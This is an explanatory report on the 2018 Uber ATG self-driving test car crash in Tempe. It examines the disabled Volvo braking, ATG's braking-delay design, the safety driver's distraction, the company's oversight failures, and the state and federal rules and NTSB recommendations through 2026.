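Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before ATG's software detected an emergency. The car traveled about 4 meters in that time, so the earlier start would have been useful but not decisive. ATG's delay in braking after it detected the emergency was a larger difference, since Volvo's system would have braked immediately.

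There is reason to be cautious about the simulation, because Volvo ran it on its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. That assumption matters on a dark road, since the simulated system needed Herzberg to be in the camera's field of view as well as within radar range. ATG's recordings show her only in about the last two seconds, half a second later than the simulated warning. Volvo's camera may have been better in the dark, but a simulation with ideal sensors can't establish that.

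The simulation results are also hard to reconcile with Volvo's stated limits. City Safety could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and could slow the car by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a bicyclist. The car was traveling slightly faster than 43 mph when the simulated braking began. Slowing by 30 mph would have left it at about 13 or 14 mph, yet the simulation gave impacts below 10 mph. The NTSB doesn't explain the difference, so the exact impact speeds deserve less confidence than the general finding that the system would have helped.

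Tests with real cars support that general finding. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, re-created the crash on a closed course, using a 2017 XC90 traveling at the same speed and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2018) describes a Thatcham test in the dark in which Volvo's system braked for a pedestrian walking a bicycle.

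IIHS also tested an XC90 on a track at 35 mph and found it extremely capable of avoiding pedestrians. In European tests, other Volvo models with the same generation of technology avoided an adult pedestrian at up to about 37 mph. Those speeds are well below 43 mph, and the energy that brakes must absorb rises with the square of speed, so the Thatcham reproduction is the most relevant of these tests.

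David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, said that Volvo's system would have prevented or mitigated the crash. The NTSB concluded only that it might have. That caution seems right for prevention, because the road was dark and the car's speed was at the edge of the system's range. Some reduction in speed is much more likely, because both the simulation and the Thatcham tests support it and because ATG's software braked so little.

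### What ATG changed

ATG shortened action suppression in stages while it tested the effects, and then removed it. The software could now brake hard to soften a collision it couldn't prevent, and ATG raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The NTSB lists no change to the braking limit of 7 m/s². ATG also left Volvo's warning and automatic braking on while its own software drove.

ATG reported that false alarms had not caused more hard braking after these changes. If so, the original delay was probably longer than it needed to be. But ATG was now testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and had made other changes to the software. Its experience there does not show how many false alarms the new rules would have caused at 45 mph in Tempe.

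The lower speed was itself an important safety measure. From 25 mph, a car can stop in about 16 meters even with the original limits on braking and jerk. The car in Tempe had about 22 meters in which to stop when the software registered the emergency.

ATG's simulation of the crash with its later software provides little evidence about the new emergency rules, because the simulated car began braking over 70 meters away, far enough to stop under the old limits.

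### Technical faults or decisions about risk?

ATG's braking software worked as designed in Tempe. It delayed for one second, calculated that it could not prevent the collision within its limits, and sounded an alert. Consumer Reports' *‘Outrageous safety lapses’ by Uber preceded fatal self-driving car crash* emphasizes that ATG made an explicit design choice not to brake just to soften a crash. Zuby similarly criticized the decision to switch off Volvo's system, telling IIHS that Uber had chosen to "forgo a safety net" while teaching an unproven system to drive.

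The choice had a technical origin, since ATG would not have needed action suppression if its software could reliably distinguish real hazards from false ones. The radar interference was also a technical problem. But ATG had other ways to handle both problems. It could have tested at lower speeds until the software improved, sounded an alert as soon as action suppression began, or resolved the conflict with Volvo's system before the crash instead of afterward.

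The braking rules are better described as decisions about risk than as technical faults. They reduced the danger and discomfort of unnecessary braking but increased the danger to anyone the software recognized too late. Some trade-off like this is unavoidable in a test car, and Templeton points out that every developer starts road tests with a car that still depends on its safety driver for many things.

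The NTSB similarly concluded that how dangerous a developmental system's limitations are depends on what other protections are in place. ATG had restricted its software's emergency braking and switched off Volvo's, so avoiding a crash in an emergency depended almost entirely on whether the safety driver was watching the road.

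## Why did the safety driver not intervene, and could she have?

Rafaela Vasquez did not intervene in time because she was looking down until about a second before the impact. What she was looking at is less certain, and it is unclear whether the usual explanation, that people are bad at supervising reliable machines, fits what she did.

### Where she was looking

A camera ATG had installed in the car filmed Vasquez throughout the trip, and the NTSB analyzed where she looked. The car spent 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. She looked toward the bottom of the center console for 34 percent of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look there lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. That look happened on her first lap, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

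In the three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down 23 times. Seven of those looks lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. The final look began about 6 seconds before impact, shortly before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds. When Vasquez looked up, the car was roughly 60 feet from Herzberg and would have needed about 66 feet to stop even if she had braked fully at once. She did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

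In their report, the Tempe police put the moment she looked up even later, at 0.5 seconds before the crash, according to Sperling (2018) in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu Before Fatal Self-Driving*.

The NTSB ruled out several other explanations. It found no evidence of fatigue, although Vasquez had traveled to Tucson and back, more than 200 miles, before her evening shift. Nobody tested her for drugs, but a police specialist who examined her at the scene saw no grounds for a test. She also had experience with the job. She had completed at least three weeks of training, including time on a closed course where motorized dummies stood in for pedestrians, and had driven this loop 73 times with the software in control. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert indicated that the software was about to switch off, and she took over within three seconds.

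### The two phones

Police obtained records from the video streaming service Hulu. Claims Journal (2018) reported that Vasquez's account had streamed the television singing contest *The Voice* for 42 minutes that night, until 9:59 p.m. The NTSB puts the start at 9:16 p.m., so the stream covered the whole trip on public roads.

Vasquez had given NTSB investigators a different account, saying that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving, that her company phone was on the passenger seat, and that just before the crash she was using the tablet on which operators recorded events. But the tablet's data show that she had not touched it since switching the software back on 19 minutes before the crash.

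Police and the NTSB concluded that she had been watching the show. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, later argued in *Defendant’s Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that investigators had confused two phones. They say her personal phone, in a gold case, lay on the passenger seat and played the show through the car's speakers, which Uber allowed. They say she kept looking at her work phone, in a black case near her right knee, because Uber required operators to follow messages on Slack, a workplace chat application.

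As evidence for this, the lawyers say that a police examination of both phones found the Hulu app only on the gold one. They also say that the video shows her placing the black phone by her knee before the trip and reaching toward the passenger seat for the gold phone after the crash. The NTSB's evidence on this point is indirect because the phone in the console was outside the camera's view.

The detective in the case had also relied on timing, noting that she took a phone out of her purse at around the time the streaming began. By the NTSB's account, however, she put the phone in the console about 15 minutes before the drive started, and the streaming began about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the two events were probably at least 10 minutes apart.

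There are also good reasons to doubt the lawyers' account. They put the phones in different places from those Vasquez described to the NTSB, and the agency's summary of her interview does not mention Slack. ATG prohibited phone use in its written policy and instructed operators to pull over or finish the route before reporting a takeover to a supervisor. The lawyers claim that in practice Uber disciplined operators who did not answer messages promptly. That is possible, but 11 minutes out of 31.5 is a lot of time to spend reading work messages.

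The messages themselves would be the best evidence. In *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to prosecutors, Kratter and Morrison (2022) describe a constant stream of them but cite none from that evening. Their motion suggests this is because the software police used in 2018 could not detect Slack messages.

The detective testified that Vasquez looked down at least 166 times and sometimes smiled or laughed. This is consistent with her watching a show, but she could also have been listening to one while reading messages. In their written reply, the prosecutors did not rebut the evidence about the phones. They called it an "alternative account" that she could present at trial, but the case ended without a trial.

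The record shows that Vasquez repeatedly looked into the console while a show was streaming, but not that she was watching it. I would still consider watching the show the likelier explanation if I had to choose based on her interview and ATG's written rules.

 

The NTSB concluded that Vasquez was distracted by her "personal" phone, but the video does not establish which phone she was looking at. Although her eyes were off the road either way, the distinction matters for explaining the crash. If she was watching television, she broke a company rule for her own entertainment, but if she was reading Slack, the company had given her a second task that competed with watching the road.

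### How much time an attentive driver had

When the sensors first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was near the end of a long curve and had not yet come out from under a highway overpass. Drivers in a curve don't usually look outside their lane, so the NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed her at that point. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet away and Herzberg had just entered the next lane. An attentive driver would normally have been looking in her direction by then.

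The NTSB calculated that a car braking at 0.92 g from 44 mph stops in 2.1 seconds. It concluded that the driver could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight section of road, or within 3.5 seconds of the car first detecting Herzberg. It summarized this as 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

The agency apparently subtracted the stopping time from the time to impact. Kratter and Morrison point out that 3.9 minus 2.1 is 1.8, not 1.9, but the larger problem is subtracting at all, because 3.9 seconds is how long the car took to reach Herzberg without hard braking. A car that brakes to a stop averages only half its original speed, so two seconds of braking use up only as much road as one second at its original speed.

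It is more accurate to calculate by distance:

- At 44 mph, the car travels 64.5 feet per second. Braking at 0.92 g slows it by 29.6 feet per second every second.
- The stopping distance is 64.5² / (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet.
- This leaves 243 − 70 = 173 feet in which to notice Herzberg and respond.
- The car covers 173 feet in about 2.7 seconds.

The same method gives about 4.3 seconds from the first detection, instead of 3.5. In practice the driver would have had slightly less time, because few people immediately brake as hard as they can.

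A driver could thus have waited until about 1.2 seconds before impact, when ATG's software registered an emergency.

According to Kratter and Morrison, the Tempe police detective used a shorter distance, estimating that a normal driver who was not expecting Herzberg would have noticed her from 143 feet. He calculated that the car would have stopped in time if the driver reacted in 0.5 seconds, but would have hit her at 12 mph if the driver took 1.25 seconds, the top of the range he had found in published studies. The lawyers say that he told the grand jury the crash "should have been easily avoided" without disclosing the second result.

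The detective used a reaction time of 0.5 seconds because he thought Vasquez had reacted that quickly after looking up. But the NTSB found that she looked up one second before impact. If so, she took about a second to start steering, and his method would give a reaction time twice as long.

The table below uses the same braking force for both starting points, but a speed of 44 mph for the NTSB's and 43.5 mph for the police's.

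| Time to notice and brake | From 243 feet (NTSB) | From 143 feet (police) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Stops 140 feet short | Stops 43 feet short |
| 1.25 seconds | Stops 92 feet short | Hits at 12 mph |
| 2 seconds | Stops 44 feet short | Hits at 38 mph |
| 2.5 seconds | Stops 11 feet short | Hits without braking |
| 3 seconds | Hits at 24 mph | Hits without braking |

Whether the safety driver could have intervened in time depends heavily on when a driver would have noticed Herzberg. Kratter and Morrison argue that the detective would have reached a completely different conclusion if he had started from 243 feet. That conclusion would have been worse for their client, because even the slower reaction time would have left the car more than 90 feet to spare.

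The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That seems right, and the NTSB's method of calculation made the conclusion more cautious than necessary.

### Drivers who watch and still react late

These reaction times apply to someone who is driving. A person supervising an automated car also has to decide that the car will not handle the hazard itself, and that can take time even when they are looking straight at the hazard.

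*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports a test-track experiment in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable but imperfect automated car. After about 30 minutes, a vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automated car would not avoid. The researchers had explained the system's limits and the drivers' responsibility to supervise it, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object. The researchers concluded that those drivers had seen the object but expected the car to handle it.

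The share who crashed may not apply to Tempe, where the hazard was a person walking across a lit street rather than an object hidden by another vehicle. But Vasquez would have had similar reasons to wait. ATG expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. The car had also begun to slow slightly for its right turn, which an attentive operator could have mistaken for a response to Herzberg.

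Her experience may have had the same effect. Kratter and Morrison say she had never encountered a jaywalker in her 73 laps of this loop. But she and other operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving, though possibly on other routes. If the software usually handled them, each encounter would have given her another reason to trust it.

An attentive safety driver would probably have prevented the crash. But if having to judge what the car would do had doubled the driver's reaction time from 1.25 to 2.5 seconds, only 0.2 of the 2.7 seconds available would have remained. The driver would have been much more likely to slow the car before impact than to stop it completely, but slowing it could still have greatly improved Herzberg's chances of survival.

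### Automation complacency

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system poorly, usually because the system rarely fails. The agency cited evidence of complacency from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket.

The classic experiment is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Forty people used a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for the others.

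After about 20 minutes, participants using a system with constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than those using one whose reliability varied. The researchers took this as a sign of complacency, since people seem to have stopped checking a system that behaved consistently. But participants whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the system was.

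Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this and later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

These findings fit Tempe only in part. Vasquez was supervising an automated system that almost always worked, on a loop she knew well, and her experience would not have protected her. But the participants in the experiment neglected the automated task because the researchers had given them other work. The tablet required nothing from Vasquez in the last 19 minutes of her trip, so monitoring was almost her only official task unless Uber required her to follow Slack. Half an hour in a laboratory is also a poor guide to months of night shifts, when boredom could matter much more.

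### Complacency or choice?

The NTSB described the 26.5-second look as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction" and also attributed Vasquez's prolonged distraction to complacency. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, similarly wrote in a separate statement that she knew phone use was prohibited, and explained her behavior by noting that she had made the same trip successfully 73 times.

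The driver could have been complacent and still have chosen to look away, if complacency explains why the choice seemed safe. Someone who has watched a car drive itself around the same loop dozens of times has learned that looking away usually has no consequences, and may then do it on purpose.

But complacency is not needed to explain the choice, because people also use their phones while driving ordinary cars. The stream started before the car reached a public road, so if Vasquez was watching it, any complacency must have developed over her earlier shifts rather than during a dull trip that night. Video from those shifts might have shown whether she looked down more often as the months passed, but the NTSB reports no such comparison.

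Some evidence suggests that her behavior was not unusual. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it seldom checked its recordings. The true number was probably higher, but nobody knows by how much, so the figure does not show that most operators did the same.

Kratter and Morrison argue from the research that if inattention is typical of people who supervise automation, it cannot be a gross deviation from how a reasonable person would behave, which the charge of negligent homicide required. But common behavior, such as speeding, can still be unreasonable. The research shows that people's attention tends to lapse when they monitor reliable systems, but it does not show that a reasonable person would stream a television show while doing so. The argument is considerably stronger if the driver was reading messages that her employer required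 her to read.

How much of her behavior was a choice matters less for preventing another crash. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. Leveson regards operator error as a product of the environment in which it occurs, so reducing it means changing that environment. By the night of the crash, ATG had removed the second operator from the car and rarely looked at the video from the car's cameras, so Vasquez could look down for 26.5 seconds on one lap and do it again on the next without anyone noticing.

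## What had the company and its regulators done or left undone?

Vasquez was one of 254 operators at ATG's test center in Tempe, which had 40 test cars and 16 supervisors. ATG had more than 1,000 employees, but according to the NTSB, none worked solely on assessing the risks of testing on public roads. Arizona did not require ATG to submit such an assessment, and the federal government only encouraged companies to describe how they handled safety.

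### Safety policy and promotion

The NTSB judged ATG against the four parts of a safety management system, as the Federal Aviation Administration defines them. Safety policy sets out a company's methods, responsibilities and structure. Safety risk management is how the company decides which controls it needs for the hazards it expects. Safety assurance is how it continually checks whether those controls work, and safety promotion is the training and communication that spread a safety culture among employees. No federal rule required a company testing self-driving cars to have such a system, so the NTSB was holding ATG to good practice in transportation.

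ATG had no safety division and no safety plan that assigned responsibility for assessing risk. Its head of operations ran the tests and, as safety manager, also had to judge whether they were safe enough to run, despite having no experience in safety management.

ATG barred its operators from using phones, required them to wear seat belts, limited them to 10 hours of driving, and required drug tests before hiring, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after an accident. But it applied the drug-testing rule only sporadically, and Vasquez never took a test before or during her employment. Her supervisor reached the scene immediately after the crash, but neither the supervisor nor any other manager asked her to take one. ATG had no program for managing fatigue, only a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without being punished.

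Safety promotion was similarly weak. Trainers went over the phone rule in an operator's first week, but it was part of a larger booklet, and operators did not sign it separately, as is usual in the industry.

Some of these gaps probably made no difference in the crash. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor, so a drug test would have changed nothing, and Vasquez had been taught the phone rule whether or not she had signed it. The NTSB treated the gap in drug testing as evidence of ATG's attitude, since a company that doesn't enforce one safety rule may not enforce others. That inference is reasonable, but missing controls that bear directly on the crash are stronger evidence against ATG.

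### A hazard that ATG expected

The clearest failure of risk management concerned people who cross in the middle of the road. ATG's software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there, even though ATG trained its operators for this situation on a closed course. Operators also met jaywalkers on the road, "routinely" according to one passage of the NTSB's report and "occasionally" according to another.

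ATG's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if someone had crossed outside a crosswalk on just one lap in a thousand, ATG would have had about 50 such encounters to learn from. The NTSB concluded that ATG should have anticipated this hazard and had not managed it adequately.

With emergency braking restricted, ATG relied mainly on the safety driver to manage the hazard. A developer cannot wait for perfect software before testing, but the NTSB expected several layers of protection, so that no single failure would be enough to kill someone. Because ATG relied so heavily on one layer, it had a strong reason to make sure that layer worked.

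In March 2015, the engineering association SAE International published guidelines for testing prototype self-driving cars on public roads. They covered how to train and oversee operators, and advised developers to move gradually to more complex routes. The NTSB does not say whether ATG used them.

### From two operators to one

When Vasquez started at ATG in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat and used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and note anything unusual. In September and October 2017, ATG gave both jobs to one person. Vasquez, who had begun training as a tagger, switched to training as a sole operator on 25 October.

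ATG told the NTSB that switching from two operators per car to one was an operational decision that let it put more cars on the road. It said a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for the driver to do. With 254 operators, ATG could staff 127 cars in pairs or 254 cars with one operator each. According to Business Insider, ATG had driven one million test miles by September 2017 and more than three million by the time of the crash.

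Fortune (2018), citing *The New York Times*, reported that ATG had switched to lone operators despite safety concerns among staff. Business Insider reported that employees had warned managers that a lone operator might be less likely to stay alert for long periods. An Uber spokesperson told the site that the company had made the change "slowly".

The NTSB raised two objections to using one operator instead of two. A single operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and there was no second person who might notice a hazard. Only the second objection seems to have mattered in Tempe, because the tablet's data show that Vasquez was not using it just before the crash.

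It is hard to say how much the second person would have helped. A tagger mainly watched a laptop, and might have been looking at it when Herzberg stepped into the road. The NTSB suggested that a second operator also reminds the driver what he or she is supposed to be doing. This seems more important than having a second person watch the road, because few people would stream a television show, or look down for 26 seconds at a time, with a colleague in the next seat.

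The change also weakened another of ATG's protections. ATG encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but no colleague was there to see what a lone operator was doing, and nobody ever reported Vasquez.

ATG told investigators that it dropped the second operator because of the tablet and because it wanted to run more cars. Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, gave a different explanation. He said ATG did so because the car was performing so well, and he called the decision a case of automation complacency by the company itself.

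### Video that supervisors rarely watched

Every ATG test car had a camera facing the driver, so the company could check what its lone operators were doing. ATG told the NTSB that managers made random checks of the video, but it could not document how often. It said the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that someone had broken a rule.

ATG's disciplinary policy classed using a phone while operating a car as a "critical" offense, which was supposed to lead to dismissal. In the eleven months to February 2018, ATG caught 18 operators breaking this rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB does not explain why those nine kept their jobs.

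ATG knew from these cases that some of its operators were using phones in moving test cars. Halfway through those eleven months, it began putting only one operator in each car, and the NTSB found no sign that ATG checked the video more often afterward.

Investigators found no evidence that anyone at ATG had looked at video of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The award was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which could be judged without checking where she looked while the car was driving.

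With 254 operators and 16 supervisors, each supervisor was responsible for about 16 people and could have checked ten minutes of video of each one every week in less than three hours. On the night of the crash, Vasquez was looking down for about a third of the time that the car was moving, so almost any ten minutes of that trip would have revealed a problem. Nobody has published an analysis of her earlier shifts, so it's uncertain whether a check would have caught her in time. Operators might also have behaved differently if they had known that somebody would be watching.

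### What insiders told the press

The NTSB's report does not cover warnings inside ATG or pressure from its managers. The evidence for these comes from journalists, who relied on leaked documents and on employees they mostly did not name. This evidence is weaker than the NTSB's, and some of the employees had quarrels with the people they described.

The best-documented warning came from Robbie Miller, a manager in the group that ran the tests. The Information, a technology news site, published an email he sent on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash. The recipients included Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behavior by the operator or the technology. He also warned that some operators lacked proper training and that ATG did not dismiss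 people who made repeated mistakes.

Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) adds that Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car. He left Uber the same month. Fortune (2018) reports that The Information verified his claims with current and former employees.

One of Miller's claims is hard to reconcile with the official record. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February", which would be about 14 times that month. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and other incidents in 18 months, only about two a month, but it left out cars that people were driving. Miller may have included those, or scrapes too small to report. If so, his figure is better evidence of how ATG managed its operators than of how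 its software performed.

In November 2018, Business Insider described a similar email that a lead safety driver sent to Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash. The driver complained about long hours, poor communication and the move to one operator. This may be a second warning or another description of Miller's email. ATG's leaders had only days to respond, so the email does not show that they would have ignored it. The employees' objections in the fall of 2017 are more damaging, because ATG had about five months to act on them.

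Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. Its most serious claim is that ATG limited the car's emergency braking partly to impress Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become Uber's chief executive in 2017. According to its sources, ATG's leaders feared that he would cancel the project and planned to take him on a demonstration ride around April 2018. In November 2017, a member of the product team sent a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

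The engineers gave safety as their reason, writing that such maneuvers were risky if the safety driver did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. ATG later told the NTSB something similar about false alarms. An employee made the connection to passenger comfort, pointing out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. A shorter Business Insider article presents the wish to impress Khosrowshahi more firmly as part of the motive.

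The documents support only the claim that managers were asking for smoother rides while engineers were limiting the car's braking. The engineers may have been sincere about safety and still have been under pressure, since braking for a hazard that doesn't exist is both dangerous and unpleasant.

The order of events matters more than the motive. If Business Insider has the dates right, ATG removed the second operator in September and October, and its engineers removed hard braking in November, assuming the remaining operator would take over. Each decision may have seemed defensible to the people who made it, but together they left one person with much more to prevent and nobody to help. One engineer told the site that teams often did not know when another team had disabled a feature, and part of a safety manager's job is to notice how such changes combine.

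Employees also said that ATG had tested too little in safer settings. One described its computer simulations before the crash as almost nonexistent, and others said that nobody coordinated the tests on closed tracks. Uber replied that it was addressing both problems, and it had hired a simulation engineer in February 2018.

The claim about incentives is better supported than most of the others because Uber partly confirmed it. ATG had measured its progress by how many miles its cars drove without human help, so an operator who took control made that figure worse. According to Business Insider, Uber admitted in its safety report that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". Former employees also blamed bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had since abolished them. There is no evidence that these incentives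 influenced Vasquez, who failed to take over because she wasn't looking.

### The reforms and the end of ATG

ATG stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018, when it laid off Vasquez. It then reviewed its own practices and commissioned an outside review. By the time it resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it had changed most of what the NTSB would later criticize.

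Each car again carried two people. The one in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and could do this for at most 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 hours. The one in the passenger seat used the tablet and served as a second observer. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Such a system would have sounded the chime during Vasquez's 26.5-second look down on her first lap.

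ATG also created a safety department, headed by a newly hired specialist, and made it independent of the teams that developed and tested the car. ATG began regular drug testing and had operators sign the phone policy separately. Any employee could now raise a concern and ask for testing to stop. ATG expected to finish its safety management system by 2024.

The NTSB thought that the organizational changes might do the most good in the long term, but said only that ATG's reforms "begin" to address its problems. That caution was sensible. ATG had written better rules and followed them for some months, but only under close scrutiny and on an easy one-mile loop. Following them for years while competing with other developers would be harder.

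Some employees also feared that the company had not fixed the internal problems behind its earlier practices, according to a later Business Insider article based on interviews with ten current and former staff. In a leaked staff survey mentioned in the article, employees felt good about the safety of the cars, although many said they were stressed. Efrati, in *Infighting, ‘Busywork,’ Missed Warnings*, reported that Uber had spent $2.5 billion and was nowhere close to a car that could drive reliably for any length of time.

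Uber later sold ATG to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer, so the reforms were never tested for long under the management that introduced them.

### Arizona's rules

Arizona had deliberately required little of companies testing self-driving cars. In August 2015, the governor issued an executive order that allowed testing with or without a person in the car, as long as someone could direct its movement if necessary. Companies did not have to apply for permission.

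A second order, issued on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the state's transportation department a written statement. The statement had to confirm, among other things, that the car could bring itself to a safe state if its driving system failed. The department had no process for checking whether this was true. For cars with a person inside, the order required only that companies follow existing laws and regulations, so ATG submitted nothing.

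It makes some sense to ask less of a company that puts a person in the car as an additional protection, but only if that person is paying attention. Arizona did not ask companies how they made sure of that.

The governor suspended ATG's testing eight days after the crash. In October 2018, he ordered that an institute be created to research automated vehicles and recommend policy. But by November 2019 the state had not changed its testing rules, and the NTSB pointed out that any other developer could still test in Arizona exactly as ATG had.

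Other states asked for more. California had required permits since 2014, and its conditions included special training for operators and prior testing in a controlled setting. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them. Applicants had to explain how they would deal with tired and inattentive operators. To test above 25 mph, they needed a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. The process was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had applied, and the state had asked each of them for more information before approving a permit.

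Stricter rules might not have prevented the Tempe crash. The California conditions that the NTSB lists do not require a second operator or video checks, and ATG could have described its training program and phone policy truthfully in an application. Pennsylvania's questions about inattention are closer to what went wrong, but the state wrote them with the crash in mind. Before then, ATG had tested in Pittsburgh without any state guidance.

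The NTSB acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether state rules make testing safer. It also cited criticism of California's requirement that companies report every year how often their systems disengage, or stop driving the car. A developer can lower that number by setting its system to keep driving in doubtful situations. ATG's count of miles without human help had the same weakness.

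### Voluntary reports to the federal government

Federal rules usually cover vehicles and state rules cover drivers, but a test car does not fit this division well because its software and safety driver share the driving. The day after the NTSB adopted its report, the agency's chairman argued in his Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019), that the lack of appropriate federal and state policy left the public vulnerable to unsafe testing. He was also still concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies running similar tests.

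NHTSA had no safety standards for automated driving systems in 2018. It did not require automatic emergency braking either, so ATG broke no federal standard when it switched off Volvo's system. Instead, the agency published guidance. The 2017 version named 12 areas of safety and encouraged, but did not require, companies to submit a "safety self-assessment" describing their approach to each. NHTSA did not evaluate the assessments it received. The guidance encouraged companies only to "consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor the driver's attention, the issue that mattered most in Tempe.

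By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted a self-assessment, while 62 held a California permit for testing with an operator in January 2019. The figures come from different dates, and some of the 16 may not have tested in California, but it seems clear that most developers had not submitted a self-assessment.

According to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019), NTSB investigator Ensar Becic said that some of the reports that did arrive were detailed but others read "like marketing brochures". Board member Jennifer Homendy accused NHTSA of putting the advancement of technology before saving lives.

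ATG submitted its self-assessment in November 2018, almost eight months after the crash. An earlier one might not have revealed much. ATG could have truthfully written that its cars had cameras facing the driver and that it prohibited phones. Someone would still have had to ask how often supervisors watched the video. For this reason, the NTSB's proposal that NHTSA evaluate the self-assessments was more important than its proposal to make them mandatory.

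### The recommendations and the rules in 2026

The NTSB sent its six recommendations in letters dated 11 December 2019 and asked for answers within 90 days (NTSB, 2019). Four were still open in April 2026, according to the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the dates the agency closed the other two.

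| Number | Addressed to | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the self-assessments, including how companies monitor operators | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | Open, awaiting response |
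| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | Association of state motor vehicle administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the two measures proposed to Arizona | Closed December 2020 |
| H-19-52 | ATG | Complete its safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

A recommendation can be closed without being completed. By April 2024, ATG no longer belonged to Uber, and the NTSB's summary does not show whether anyone had finished the system.

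In its March 2020 reply, NHTSA (2020) wrote that developers did not agree on how to evaluate the information in a self-assessment from a safety perspective. It considered voluntary reports the best and quickest way to improve transparency and safety, and did not think it appropriate to require them "at this time". It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement and asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable, but the NTSB evidently did not agree.

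NHTSA's argument has some merit for software, but many of ATG's failings could have been found without measuring software. Nobody had a standard test of how well a car recognizes pedestrians, and the NTSB itself admitted that one would be difficult to develop. An official could still have found out whether the company had a safety manager, how many people sat in each car and how often supervisors checked the video. The NTSB similarly argued that rules for testing were achievable even though standards for finished self-driving cars were not yet.

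NHTSA did begin to consider broader rules, requesting comments in December 2020 on a possible framework for the safety of automated driving systems. The NTSB responded in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). In April 2026, the NTSB said there were still no federal requirements for managing safety risks when companies test these systems on public roads, and that some states had developed their own requirements but many had not. By then, the NTSB's two recommendations to Arizona had been awaiting a response for more than six years.

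In July 2026, the Trump administration was working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The government is also removing older requirements. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal that would allow cars with higher levels of automation to have no brake pedal.

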